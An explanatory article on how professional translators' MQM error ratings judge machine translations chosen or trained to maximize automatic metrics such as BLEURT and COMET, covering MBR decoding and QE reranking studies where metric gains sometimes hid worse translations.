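# Expert MQM evaluations of machine translations optimized for automatic metrics

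## What do MQM raters measure, and how is a translation optimized for a metric?

Most current machine translation systems are neural networks that assign a probability to every possible translation of a source sentence. The standard way to get a translation from such a network is beam search, which looks for an output with a high probability under the model. Greedy decoding, a simpler related method, takes the most probable next word at every step. Researchers evaluate the resulting translations with automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations quickly and cheaply, and with human raters, who are slow and expensive. The metrics are meant to predict the raters' judgments.

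A developer can optimize translations for an automatic metric by generating hundreds of candidates and keeping the one with the highest score, or by training the system until its outputs score higher. Both methods are almost guaranteed to raise the score, but they may not improve the translations. The most detailed evidence on whether they do comes from professional translators who mark errors under a protocol called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM).

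### From marked errors to a score

Two European Union research projects developed MQM between 2012 and 2018 as a general catalogue of translation errors that users could shorten or extend. Machine translation research now usually uses the version from Freitag, Foster and colleagues' *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). They hired six professional translators, all native speakers of the target language, for each of two language pairs, English to German and Chinese to English.

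A rater works through a document in order, with the source next to the translation but no human reference translation. The unit of scoring is the segment, usually one sentence. The rater highlights each error and gives it a category and a severity. Two mistranslated words count as two errors, but if a single stretch of text has several things wrong with it, only the most severe counts. In doubtful cases, the rater judges whether the wording fits the document, regardless of whether it would look odd alone or be acceptable elsewhere. The rater can mark at most five errors per segment, so if there are more, they mark the five most severe.

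The main categories are accuracy (mistranslation, omission, addition, text left untranslated), fluency (grammar, spelling, punctuation, register and the like), terminology, style, and locale conventions such as date formats. Severity is independent of category. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, a minor error is noticeable but does not lose meaning, and a neutral mark records a rater's preference and carries no penalty. If a segment is too garbled to separate into individual errors, or is unrelated to the source, the rater marks all of it as a "non-translation".

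| Mark | Weight |
|---|---|
| Non-translation (whole segment) | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral mark | 0 |

A segment's score is the sum of these weights, from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for the worst possible, so lower is better. Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 after trying values from 1 to 10, because it best balanced stable rankings against the ability to tell systems apart. A minor punctuation error adds only 0.1 because a misplaced space or the wrong style of quotation mark changes only the look of a text, and a program can easily fix it.

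Take an invented example. The German source is *Der Vorstand vertagte die Entscheidung am Dienstag auf Juni*, "On Tuesday the board postponed the decision to June." A system produces "The board on Tuesday has postponed the decision to July ." with a stray space before the full stop. The first rater marks "July" as a major mistranslation (5), "has postponed" as a minor grammar error (1) and the space as minor punctuation (0.1), for a total of 6.1. The second marks only "July" and arrives at 5. The third marks "July" and, as a minor point of style, the awkward word order, which makes 6. The segment's score is the mean of the three:

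$$\frac{6.1 + 5 + 6}{3} = 5.7$$

If the system's other two segments score 0 and 1.2, its overall score is (5.7 + 0 + 1.2) / 3 = 2.3. The first segment's score would have dropped to about 4.4 if the second rater had marked "July" as a minor error, and to about 4.0 if that rater had missed the error.

An average of 1 therefore corresponds to one minor error per segment, and an average of 5 to one major error. On news text from 2020, the two ordinary human translations into German scored 0.75 and 0.91, and the machine systems scored between 2.02 and 2.99. From Chinese into English, human translations scored about 3.5 and the machine systems 5.0 to 5.9. Scores from different test sets are not comparable, partly because the texts differ in difficulty and partly because a score is a sum, not a rate. With the same density of errors, a segment twice as long gets twice the score, unless the cap limits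 it.

With these weights, MQM mainly measures damage to meaning. In the English–German data, 24% of accuracy errors were major, compared with 2% of fluency errors, and a ranking by accuracy errors alone was almost the same as the full ranking. In the talk *A journey of MT research*, Freitag (2022) described a system built to sound more natural. Its minor errors fell from 395 to 275, while its major errors rose from 113 to 132. The 19 extra major errors added 95 points, offsetting most of the reduction from the 120 fewer minor errors, so the score only fell from 0.91 to 0.88. A real change in style may therefore barely affect the total score, which is a reason to look at the error counts as well.

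### Why experts replaced the crowd

Until 2020, researchers judged metrics against the human evaluation at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which runs competitions between systems. Its raters scored each segment from 0 to 100. Crowd workers rated translations into English by comparing them with a human reference, while a mix of researchers and translators rated translations out of English.

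There is no ground truth for checking human raters, so Freitag proposed anchor points, which are orderings that any sound evaluation should reproduce. A professional human translation should not rank below machine output, and a system tuned for news should not rank below a general-purpose one on news. The 2020 WMT ratings failed the first check. For English–German, they ranked three human translations first, fourth and tenth out of ten, while the MQM raters ranked them first, second and third. The tenth-place translation was a deliberate paraphrase, correct but far from the wording of the source. For Chinese–English, the WMT ranking of systems correlated negatively with the MQM ranking.

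The paraphrase matters because metric-optimized translations also tend to stray from the literal wording. Freitag and colleagues took its low rank as support for the view that crowd workers favour literal translations that are easy to check. MQM raters must point to an error before taking off points, so they have less room to penalize a translation for being unexpected. Automatic metrics agreed better with the experts' system scores than with the old ones. Their average rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.64 instead of 0.44 for English–German and 0.44 instead of 0.31 for Chinese–English. Almost every metric matched the experts' scores more closely than the WMT raters' scores did. From 2021 the WMT competition for metrics used MQM as its standard.

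In 2020, the assumption that human translations rank above machine output could serve as a check on the raters, but now it has to be tested. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), 13 professional linguists rated English–Russian output from 2024 at length, and two machine systems received fewer error points than the human reference. The same linguists still rated the machines as less fluent.

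MQM is expensive, so some studies use cheaper protocols. In pSQM (professional Scalar Quality Metric), professional translators rate each segment from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar). Its ranking of systems mostly agreed with MQM's in 2020, but the correlation on single segments was only about 0.5. It also doesn't record which errors a translation contains. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced ESA, in which raters mark error spans and their severity, as in MQM, but don't categorize the errors. They then give an overall score from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view. In the paper's English–German trial, raters needed a median of 34 seconds per segment for ESA and 49 for MQM, and the two protocols ordered pairs of systems equally well when checked against WMT's own MQM ratings.

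### How small a difference can the ratings show?

Expert raters disagree with each other, most of all about minor errors. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured agreement between independent rounds of MQM ratings and found a Krippendorff's alpha well below 0.667, the customary minimum for tentative conclusions. They add that this minimum may be unrealistic for such a subjective task. Even so, disagreement about minor errors makes good systems harder to compare, because the better the systems are, the more the comparison depends on those errors.

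Raters also miss errors. When Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, had professionals revise their own earlier annotations, the raters kept more than 80% of their marks unchanged and added new marks equal to 30% to 41% of the original number. The number of errors found also depends heavily on the rater and the time spent. Kocmi and colleagues repeated an MQM evaluation with a different group of experienced annotators, who marked 0.53 error spans per segment where the original raters had marked 3.37. Popov and colleagues' linguists, who spent a median of more than six minutes on a segment, found about seven times as many errors as the official ESA raters. Their ratings could separate all eight translations, while the official ratings formed only four groups. The linguists used a new protocol, but this explains only part of the difference, because a control group using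 ordinary ESA with more time and stricter entry requirements also found five times as many errors. Since the same translations can get an MQM score of 1.2 from one team and 7.1 from another, only comparisons within one evaluation mean much.

Differences between raters can outweigh differences between systems, even within one evaluation. In the 2020 English–German data, the most lenient of the six raters gave an average score of 1.69 and the strictest 2.45. This difference of 0.76 is most of the gap between the best and worst machine systems. If the strict rater happened to get more of system A's output and the lenient one more of system B's, B would look better even if its translations were no better. All systems' versions of a document should therefore go to the same rater, so that the rater's strictness affects them equally. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human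 Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested this on nearly 140,000 segment ratings. They simulated many small evaluations from the data and measured the probability that every significant difference between systems in one evaluation would have the same direction in another. For English–German, giving all versions of a document to the same rater roughly doubled that probability compared with free assignment. On a fixed budget, rating many documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many twice.

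Researchers commonly use a permutation test to decide whether the difference between two systems' mean scores is more than luck. They randomly swap the system labels on scores for the same documents and recompute the difference in means, repeating this several hundred times. If random labels produce a gap as large as the real one in at most 5% of the runs, the difference counts as significant. Riley and colleagues swapped labels for whole documents because segments from one document are not independent.

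Small gaps in MQM scores are suspect because a few rating decisions can account for them. On 1,000 segments, a difference of 0.1 MQM points per segment totals 100 points, which equals 20 major errors, or 25 errors that a rater marked as major but might have marked as minor. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a ranking of systems needs about 950 rated segments per system for English–German, and about 3,700 for Chinese–English, to reach an expected correlation of 0.9 with the full-data ranking. Many evaluations of optimized translations are smaller than that. A nonsignificant difference in such a study does not show that two methods are equally good, because the sample may be too small to detect the gap.

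### Metrics trained on human ratings

Older metrics such as BLEU and chrF are lexical, meaning they count the words or characters that a translation shares with a human reference, so a good translation that uses different words scores badly. Learned metrics use a neural network instead. Developers take a language model already trained on large amounts of text and train it further on translations that people have rated, adjusting its weights until its predicted scores are close to the human ones.

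BLEURT, the metric in the first expert study of this kind, takes a translation and a reference and outputs one number. Its first version was trained on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2018, adjusted to put lenient and strict raters on the same scale. A second version added the 2019 ratings and artificial examples, including random sentence pairs, to train it to recognize very bad translations. Quality estimation (QE) metrics score the translation against the source, without a reference.

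Newer metrics follow the experts' protocol more closely. MetricX-24 outputs a number between 0 and 25, the range of an MQM segment score. Training for its successor still begins with the older 0-to-100 ratings from 2015 to 2023, according to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025). Its developers rescale its output to the MQM and ESA scales. AutoMQM models mark error spans and assign severities, as a rater would, and one version was trained on the WMT's MQM annotations from 2020 to 2022.

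All these metrics are therefore trained to imitate the kind of human judgment later used to test them. Training aims for close agreement between metric and raters on translations like those in the training data, so that agreement is weak evidence of how well the metric judges other kinds of translation. The metric can also pick up the raters' habits. If raters tend to overlook stilted phrasing, a metric trained on their ratings is not trained to penalize it, and an expert evaluation with the same habits will not reveal the omission.

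### Choosing or training for the metric

Beam search is based on the assumption that the most probable translation is the best one. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) includes a counterexample, a German sentence about an outbreak that came *mit Ansage*, roughly "as anyone could have foretold". Beam search translated the phrase literally and wrongly as "with announcement". Two human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue", but the model gave their versions far lower probabilities. A model may well be able to produce better translations than the ones it ranks highest, and a metric offers another way to look for them.

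Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding does this by comparing candidates with each other. Let $u(h, r)$ be the score that a metric, here called the utility metric, gives to a translation $h$ when $r$ is the reference. Ideally one would choose the $h$ with the highest average score over all the references that human translators might write. Those are unknown, so the translations that the model itself produces stand in for them. The developer samples a candidate pool $\mathcal{H}$ from the model and lets every candidate serve as a "pseudo-reference" for the others:

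$$h^{\text{MBR}} = \underset{h \in \mathcal{H}}{\arg\max}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{H}} u(h, y)$$

Suppose the model produces three candidate translations of the sentence about the board. A is "The board moved the decision on Tuesday to June", B is "On Tuesday the board put off the decision until June", and C is "The board will meet in June". The calculation below uses invented utilities.

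| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

MBR decoding returns B, even if A is the most probable of the three. It rejects C, which is fluent but wrong, because the other candidates do not resemble it. The number of metric calls grows with the square of the number of candidates, so the 1,000 candidates used in the study by Freitag and colleagues require a million calls for one sentence.

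QE reranking is cheaper. It scores each candidate once, against the source $x$, and keeps the winner:

$$h^{\text{QE}} = \underset{h \in \mathcal{H}}{\arg\max}\ \text{QE}(x, h)$$

Reranking a pool of 1,000 candidates takes 1,000 metric calls, and the number of calls grows linearly with the pool, as *When is more search useful?* (2026) notes. If the QE metric gives A 0.78, B 0.81 and, by mistake, C 0.84, reranking selects C. It depends wholly on the metric being right about each candidate, without the safeguard that MBR decoding gets from comparing each candidate with the rest of the pool. The two methods can also be combined. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) treats them as variants of one scheme, in which a system generates candidates and then ranks them by a single metric or a weighted mixture of several.

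Unlike both of these methods, metric-reward training changes the translation model itself. In the reinforcement-learning form, the model translates a sentence, a metric scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make high-scoring outputs more probable, which amounts to maximizing the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[R(x, y)]$. A simpler form selects good outputs with MBR decoding or reranking and then trains the model to reproduce them. The idea is older than learned metrics. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts that early attempts rewarded word overlap and produced disfluent text with high scores, a problem that metrics of meaning reduced. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that adds together a MetricX score, an AutoMQM score computed automatically with the same standard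 weights as expert MQM, chrF, and the score of a model that penalizes unnatural phrasing.

### Three ways MBR decoding can fail

Freitag and colleagues listed three pitfalls before they ran their experiments. One is that the translation model may be poor, so that its samples poorly represent what human translators would write. In the example above, if the model had produced C three times and A and B once each, the means would be 0.52 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.70 for C, and the wrong translation would be chosen because it made up most of the samples. The safeguard protects only against errors that the model rarely makes.

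The metric may also be unreliable when the reference is machine-made, because its developers trained it with human references, and a clumsy or mistaken pseudo-reference differs from those.

An automatic check covers both of these. The translation selected by MBR decoding is scored with the same metric, but against a real human reference. If it still beats the beam search output, the samples were good enough to stand in for human translations. The larger model in the study passed this check with every metric tested.

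The remaining pitfall is that the metric may be unreliable on the translations it selects, which can differ from anything in its training data. Selection makes this worse because the highest-scoring of a thousand candidates is likely to be good, but also likely to be overrated by the metric. Scoring that candidate with the same metric against a better reference does not correct the overrating. The 2020 data had already suggested that metrics can be less reliable on unfamiliar text. When Freitag and colleagues added human translations to the English–German systems being ranked, the metrics' average correlation with the expert ranking fell from 0.64 to 0.12.

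Checking whether this has happened requires raters who judge the translations independently of the metric. In an MQM evaluation, the raters do not know which system produced which translation. The metric–human gap is the difference between the improvement measured by the metric and the improvement the raters find.

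## Did experts prefer MBR translations to beam search?

MBR decoding is older than neural translation, and until 2021 researchers mostly used it with lexical metrics. Eikema and Aziz (2020) renewed the case for it in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* They found that even the most probable translations of a sentence carry so little of the total probability that the top one is "essentially arbitrary". Random samples from the same model matched the statistics of real translations well, while beam search output deviated from them. These findings suggest that MBR, which compares many samples, can use more of what the model has learned.

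Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) were the first to combine MBR decoding with learned metrics, in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Neural Metrics of Translation Quality*, later published as *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*. Professional translators evaluated the translations using MQM. The researchers trained one model for English–German and one for German–English, each with about 375 million parameters. The test set, newstest2021, has about 1,000 news segments in each direction. For each source segment, they sampled 1,000 translations from the model, choosing each word at random in proportion to its probability. The baseline was beam search with a beam of four, which keeps the four best partial translations at each step.

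The experiments used MBR decoding with five utility metrics. Two were lexical metrics, chrF and sentence-level BLEU. A third, YiSi, compares words by their vectors in a language model, so a synonym counts as a partial match, but it was not trained on human ratings. The other two were BLEURT v0.1 and v0.2. Nine translators marked errors, four in the German output and five in the English.

The team trained its models without label smoothing, a common technique that improves translations a little but distorts the model's probabilities. Leaving it out slightly weakened the baseline, lowering its score by about half a BLEU point.

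### The MQM scores

| Output | English–German | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.030 | 0.345 |
| MBR with BLEU | 1.855 | 0.323 |
| MBR with chrF | 2.139 | 0.380 |
| MBR with YiSi | 2.445 | 0.307 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 1.571 | 0.302 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 1.661 | 0.272 |

MBR translations into German that used the two BLEURT versions had error scores 23% and 18% lower than beam search. Both improvements were significant at the 0.001 level, and major errors became rarer in several common categories. MBR with BLEU gave a smaller, nonsignificant improvement, while MBR with chrF and YiSi did worse than beam search.

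Oddly, the YiSi translations scored 0.415 worse than the beam search output, even though they shared most of its wording. This difference was bigger than the gain from BLEURT v0.2. In the other translation direction, YiSi did slightly better than beam search. The paper does not explain the loss or report whether it was significant.

From German into English, BLEURT v0.2 again beat beam search, by 21%, but no difference in this direction was significant. The gap of 0.073 equals about 15 major errors over 1,000 segments. Raters marked few errors in any of the outputs, perhaps partly because they were lenient, so the evaluation had little power to detect differences. Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023), in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, later had professionals rate translations of the same test set, including one of the same human translations. That human translation received an error score of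 0.447 in the first study and 1.26 in the second. In the later study, MBR decoding with BLEURT beat beam search in all four language directions tested, so the German–English improvement was probably real, although the first evaluation could not establish it.

For all five utility metrics, MBR translations scored higher than beam search on the metric used to select them, in both directions, even when scored against a human reference. Into German, chrF rose from 62.5 to 64.1 and YiSi from 85.3 to 86.0, the two cases where the experts found more errors than in beam search. BLEURT v0.2 rose from 71.6 to 79.0, and the experts also judged those translations better.

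The experts disagreed with BLEURT on some rankings. BLEURT v0.2 scored the output selected using v0.2 higher than the output selected using v0.1 (79.0 against 77.1), while the experts rated the v0.1 output slightly better. BLEURT v0.2 also scored both outputs above a human translation (75.6), in which the experts found far fewer errors. The 2020 version of COMET-QE, a quality estimation metric from another developer, scored the v0.2 output well above beam search (43.4 against 36.0), but the 2021 version scored them almost the same (10.8 against 10.9).

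The study therefore supports MBR decoding with BLEURT more than MBR decoding in general. YiSi also relies on a neural network, so the gain probably comes partly from BLEURT's training on human ratings. But BLEURT was the only one of the five metrics trained that way, and it differs from YiSi in other ways too.

### Why BLEURT changed the wording and overlap metrics did not

The translations selected by BLEU, chrF and YiSi closely resembled the beam search output, while those selected by BLEURT did not. Log-probability and cross-BLEU both show this for English–German. Log-probability measures how likely a translation is under the model, with values closer to zero meaning more likely. Cross-BLEU applies BLEU to two machine outputs, using one as the reference for the other, so it measures how similar their wording is rather than their quality.

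| Output | Log-probability | Cross-BLEU with beam search | BLEU against a human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | −11.5 | – | 34.3 |
| MBR with BLEU | −11.2 | 77.0 | 34.7 |
| MBR with chrF | −13.2 | 69.8 | 34.2 |
| MBR with YiSi | −11.4 | 71.9 | 34.2 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | −18.7 | 50.6 | 29.2 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | −24.4 | 39.8 | 25.4 |

If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, the difference between −11.5 and −24.4 means that the model assigned a typical BLEURT v0.2 choice a probability about 400,000 times lower than that of the beam search translation. The cross-BLEU of 39.8 also shows that changing the selection method changed the wording more than changing the entire system did. Three of the best systems in that year's WMT competition, built by other organizations, had cross-BLEU scores of 54 to 62 with the same beam search output.

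When MBR decoding uses an overlap metric, it favors candidates that share the most words with the other samples. Those are generally words to which the model assigns high probability, so the chosen translations are similar to the ones beam search produces.

An invented example shows how a learned metric loosens this tie. Suppose that ten samples of a sentence differ only in the verb, with "postponed" in six of them, "put off" in two and "deferred" in two. A crude overlap metric gives 1 for the same verb and 0 for a different one, so "postponed" averages 0.6 and "deferred" 0.2. A metric that accepts synonyms might give 0.9 for a different verb. The averages are then

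$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.96 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.92.$$

The common wording's lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.04, so a slightly higher score for some other feature of a candidate can now decide the choice. That higher score may reflect a real merit or a quirk of the metric. Translations that differ more from beam search are therefore not necessarily better, and the version of BLEURT that moved further from beam search did not get the better MQM score.

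The same freedom explains the fall in BLEU from 34.3 to 25.4, because less predictable wording rarely matches the reference. The experts found fewer errors despite this fall, which would normally suggest a much worse translation if the two systems were ordinary ones. In both language directions, the two BLEURT outputs had the lowest BLEU scores, the lowest model probabilities and the best MQM scores of all the machine outputs.

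In Machine Translation Weekly's *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2021), the researcher Jindřich Libovický called this mismatch the paper's "most distressing" result and suspected a conceptual error in how translation models define the probability of a sentence. Eikema and Aziz had attributed the problem mainly to the search for the most probable output rather than to the model. The MBR results are compatible with either view, but they show that the model could produce the better translations, since all of them came from its own samples.

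### A smaller model reversed the gain

The team repeated the English–German experiment with a model of 93 million parameters, a quarter of the size. Three professional translators rated the results with pSQM, the 0-to-6 scale on which higher is better. No MQM ratings exist for this test.

| Model | Decoding | BLEU | BLEURT v0.2 | pSQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 4.47 |
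| Large | MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | 4.67 |
| Small | Beam search | 32.2 | 69.7 | 4.31 |
| Small | MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 21.8 | 70.5 | 3.55 |

With the large model, the pSQM ratings confirmed the MQM result. With the small model, the BLEURT score rose by 0.8 points, but the professionals' ratings fell by 0.76. A rating of 4 means that a translation keeps most of the meaning and has few grammar mistakes, and a rating of 2 means that it loses significant parts of the meaning. In the 2020 English–German data of Freitag and colleagues, the best and worst of seven machine systems differed by only 0.63 points on this scale. The comparison is rough because the test set and raters were different, but the loss was clearly not subtle.

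The automatic check against a human reference would not have revealed the drop in ratings, because the small model's MBR output passed it, 70.5 to 69.7. BLEU would not have revealed the drop either, because it fell by 10.4 points where the ratings dropped and by 8.9 where they rose. The only automatic warning was the size of the BLEURT gain, which was 7.4 points with the large model.

Freitag and colleagues trace the reversal to the quality of the candidate pool. A weak model supplies both poor candidates and poor pseudo-references, so they mixed the pools to separate the two effects. With candidates from the large model and pseudo-references from the small one, the BLEURT v0.2 score fell from 79.0 to 76.2. With candidates from the small model and pseudo-references from the large one, the score fell to 73.0. Poor candidates lowered the score about twice as much as poor pseudo-references,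 but nobody rated the mixed outputs, so this comparison relies on BLEURT alone.

Other automatic results are consistent with this. With all 1,000 candidates available, as few as five randomly chosen pseudo-references were enough for a large BLEURT gain over beam search. Ohashi, Honda and colleagues (2024) varied the sampling method with pools of 100 in *On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding* and scored the results with COMET, another learned metric. For English–German, the best candidate in a pool scored 86.32 on average with plain random sampling and 89.47 when the sampler excluded improbable words. When they kept the better candidate pools and changed only the pseudo-references, the final translations scored between 87.40 and 87.82.

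Plain random sampling, the method used in the 2021 experiments, lets many bad candidates into the pool. A translation model gives some probability to every item in its vocabulary, even unsuitable ones. In an example from Freitag and colleagues' 2023 study, the words and word fragments that each had a probability below 2% had a combined probability of 21.4%, so about one sample in five would continue with one of them at that point in the sentence. A few such points in a long sentence are enough to introduce a mistake, and a weaker model presumably gives more of its probability to wrong words. Comparing candidates with each other protects only against errors that are rare in the pool. QE reranking lacks even that protection, and it lowered the ratings when used with the large model's pool.

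The quality of the candidate pool explains the small BLEURT gain better than it explains the lower expert ratings. Beam search used the same small model, and BLEURT still gave the MBR output a higher score than the beam search output against a human reference. BLEURT must have penalized errors too lightly in the translations it was used to select, which is the third pitfall the team had listed beforehand.

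In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) found such a weakness in COMET. They used similarly small models, 100 samples per sentence and the same test set, and counted wrong numbers and names without collecting human quality ratings. With BLEU or chrF++, a variant of chrF, as the utility metric, about 4.5% of the numbers were genuinely wrong, compared with 7.2% for the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% for a 2021 version trained to predict MQM scores. Beam search matched the numbers in the source best. In one case, COMET selected a translation in which a musician left a band in 1980 instead of 1970. In the cases they noticed, most of the samples had the right number or name, so comparing candidates should have exposed the error, but COMET barely penalized the difference.

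## What happened when a reference-free score chose the translation?

QE reranking takes much less computation than MBR decoding, so if its translations were as good, there would be little reason to use anything else. Freitag and colleagues tested it on the larger model's English–German candidate pools, the same 1,000 unfiltered samples per sentence that they had used for MBR decoding. They reranked the pools with the 2020 and 2021 versions of COMET-QE, the best QE metrics in the two most recent WMT metrics competitions. Professional translators rated the results with pSQM, where higher is better, but no MQM ratings exist for this test.

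| Output | pSQM | COMET-QE 2020 | COMET-QE 2021 | BLEURT v0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 4.67 | 43.4 | 10.8 | 43.9 |
| Beam search | 4.47 | 36.0 | 10.9 | 26.8 |
| Reranked with COMET-QE 2020 | 4.05 | 60.6 | 11.9 | 10.2 |
| Reranked with COMET-QE 2021 | 3.44 | 43.5 | 12.8 | −12.4 |
| Human translation | – | 39.7 | 11.4 | 37.1 |

Both rerankings lowered the ratings. The newer metric lowered them more, by 1.03 points, compared with the 0.76 points the small model's ratings fell under MBR decoding. Freitag and colleagues noticed that some of the reranked translations contained crucial errors or were unrelated to the source sentence.

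Each version of COMET-QE scored its own choices above the human translation. Each also scored the other version's choices above beam search, so a developer who selected translations with one and checked them with the other would have seen an improvement. BLEURT v0.1, a reference-based metric, ranked the four machine outputs in the same order as the raters did. The translation model's probabilities did not help identify the bad choices. The reranked translations had log-probabilities of about −32, much lower than beam search at −11.5, but the human translation was lower still at −38.

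### Why one bad candidate can win

One possible reason, according to Freitag and colleagues, is that some of the unfiltered samples were partly or entirely unrelated to the source. Reranking lacks the safeguard of comparing candidates with each other, so it depends on the QE metric to recognize every such sample.

Some invented numbers show how demanding this is. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 candidates are unrelated to the source, and that the QE metric recognizes 99% of such sentences but scores the other 1% above every good candidate. If its mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one unrelated sentence gets a winning score is

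$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

Reranking keeps only the top candidate, so misjudging one bad candidate can be enough to select it. Even a metric that judges 99% of the bad candidates correctly would choose an unrelated sentence more than half the time.

Suppose a utility metric makes the same kind of mistake in 1% of its comparisons during MBR decoding, giving an unrelated candidate 0.9 against a pseudo-reference when it should give 0.2. The candidate's mean is then 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.21. A sound candidate that gets 0.7 against the 900 sound samples and 0.2 against the others has a mean of 0.65, so MBR decoding chooses it over the unrelated one.

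Averaging removes only the mistakes that vary from one comparison to the next. If a metric overrates a candidate against every pseudo-reference, the mean is also too high. Amrhein and Sennrich found that COMET makes this kind of mistake by penalizing wrong numbers too little, and MBR decoding did not correct it.

The comparison in the table also does not isolate the effect of the selection method, because the metric changed too. BLEURT v0.2 was trained on random sentence pairs, and this training, rather than the averaging, might have kept unrelated sentences out of the MBR output. However, BLEURT v0.1 was fine-tuned without those pairs, and its MBR translations scored slightly better than those of v0.2 in the MQM evaluation, so much of the effect probably came from the averaging.

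### Four ways to rank a filtered pool

In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), Patrick Fernandes and colleagues used MQM to evaluate reranking for English–German and English–Russian. The candidates for reranking can come from sampling or from beam search, which can return a list of its most probable translations instead of one.

COMET-QE's candidates in this study came from nucleus sampling. At each step, the sampler keeps the most probable words until their combined probability reaches a threshold $p$, then draws the next word from those. The threshold here was 0.6, which is strict. If the three most probable words have probabilities of 0.45, 0.20 and 0.10, only the first two remain. If the first has a probability of 0.7, it is the only option. Few of the 200 candidates in each pool can have been as bad as the worst of 1,000 unfiltered samples.

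The team compared four ranking methods. Fixed reranking relies on one QE metric, as in the test by Freitag and colleagues. Tuned reranking adds up the scores of several QE metrics, each with its own weight:

$$h^{\text{tuned}} = \underset{h \in \mathcal{H}}{\arg\max} \sum_{k} w_k\, \text{QE}_k(x, h)$$

The developer tunes the weights $w_k$ on a separate set of sentences with human translations, searching for the weights whose chosen translations score highest on a reference-based metric. Only this tuning requires the human translations. The third method is MBR decoding. The fourth uses a tuned reranker to shorten the candidate list, then MBR decoding to choose from the remaining candidates.

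A mixture of metrics can correct a mistake by one of them. In the earlier example about the board meeting, a QE metric wrongly gave candidate C 0.84 and the better candidate B 0.81. If a second metric gives C 0.50 and B 0.80, B wins with an average of 0.805 to C's 0.67. The mixture does not help if the second metric makes the same mistake.

### A different MQM scale

The scores in this study run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. A minor error has a weight of 1, a major error 5 and a critical error 10. Freitag and colleagues had dropped the critical level from their version of MQM because they expected raters to find it hard to tell critical errors from major ones.

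*Quality-Aware Decoding* gives these weights but no formula for the score. Ricardo Rei, one of its authors, had already published one with colleagues at the translation company Unbabel. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, divide the weighted errors by the length of the sentence, although the printed formula has a factor of 100 in the wrong place. *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023) has a clearer version with a maximum of 1. Multiplied by 100, it is

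$$\text{MQM} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{n_{\text{minor}} + 5\,n_{\text{major}} + 10\,n_{\text{critical}}}{n}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of words. Fernandes and colleagues probably used this formula or one close to it.

The sentence "The board on Tuesday has postponed the decision to July ." has ten words. If a rater marks the wrong month, "July", as a major error and the verb form and stray space as minor errors, the penalty is 7 and the score is 30. The same errors in a 20-word sentence would give a score of 65. If the rater marks the wrong month as critical instead, the penalty rises to 12 and the ten-word sentence scores −20. Rei and colleagues set negative scores to 0 when they trained metrics on them.

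This scale measures the density of errors instead of their sum, so it has no fixed conversion to the scale used by Freitag and colleagues. Scores are easiest to interpret by their distance from 100. An average of 95.66 means roughly 4.3 penalty points per 100 words, or a little less than one major error.

### COMET-QE lost in both languages

| Ranking method | English–German MQM | English–Russian MQM |
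|---|---|---|
| Baseline (beam search) | 95.66 | 79.78 |
| COMET-QE alone | 93.47 | 76.25 |
| MBR with COMET | 94.38 | 83.65 |
| Tuned mixture of QE metrics | little change | 85.97 |
| Tuned mixture, then MBR | little change | 86.78 |

Reranking with COMET-QE alone raised the COMET score in both language pairs but lowered the experts' score in both. The penalty, which is 100 minus the experts' score, grew by about 50% for German and 17% for Russian. The COMET score rose even though COMET, unlike COMET-QE, compares each translation with a human reference. The two metrics come from the same family of models and may share some faults.

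For Russian, the tuned mixture reduced the penalty by 31%, and adding MBR decoding increased the reduction to 35%. Both gains over the baseline were significant. MBR with COMET reduced the penalty by 19%. For German, the mixtures made little difference, and MBR with COMET increased the penalty by 29%.

The German baseline left less to correct, which may partly explain the difference. Its penalty was 4.3 points, compared with 20.2 for Russian. When most of a system's translations are already good, replacing them brings few gains, and the metric's mistakes can still introduce errors. But different people rated the two languages, so part of the gap between the baselines may come from how strict the raters were. The paper also does not report how many segments the experts rated, so it is hard to judge how large a German gain could have gone unnoticed.

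These results show that MBR decoding with a learned metric can lower expert scores even when the sampler has removed improbable words. They don't contradict the success of MBR decoding with BLEURT into German, because the metric, translation model, sampling method and MQM scale were all different.

### Was it the samples, the single score or the metric?

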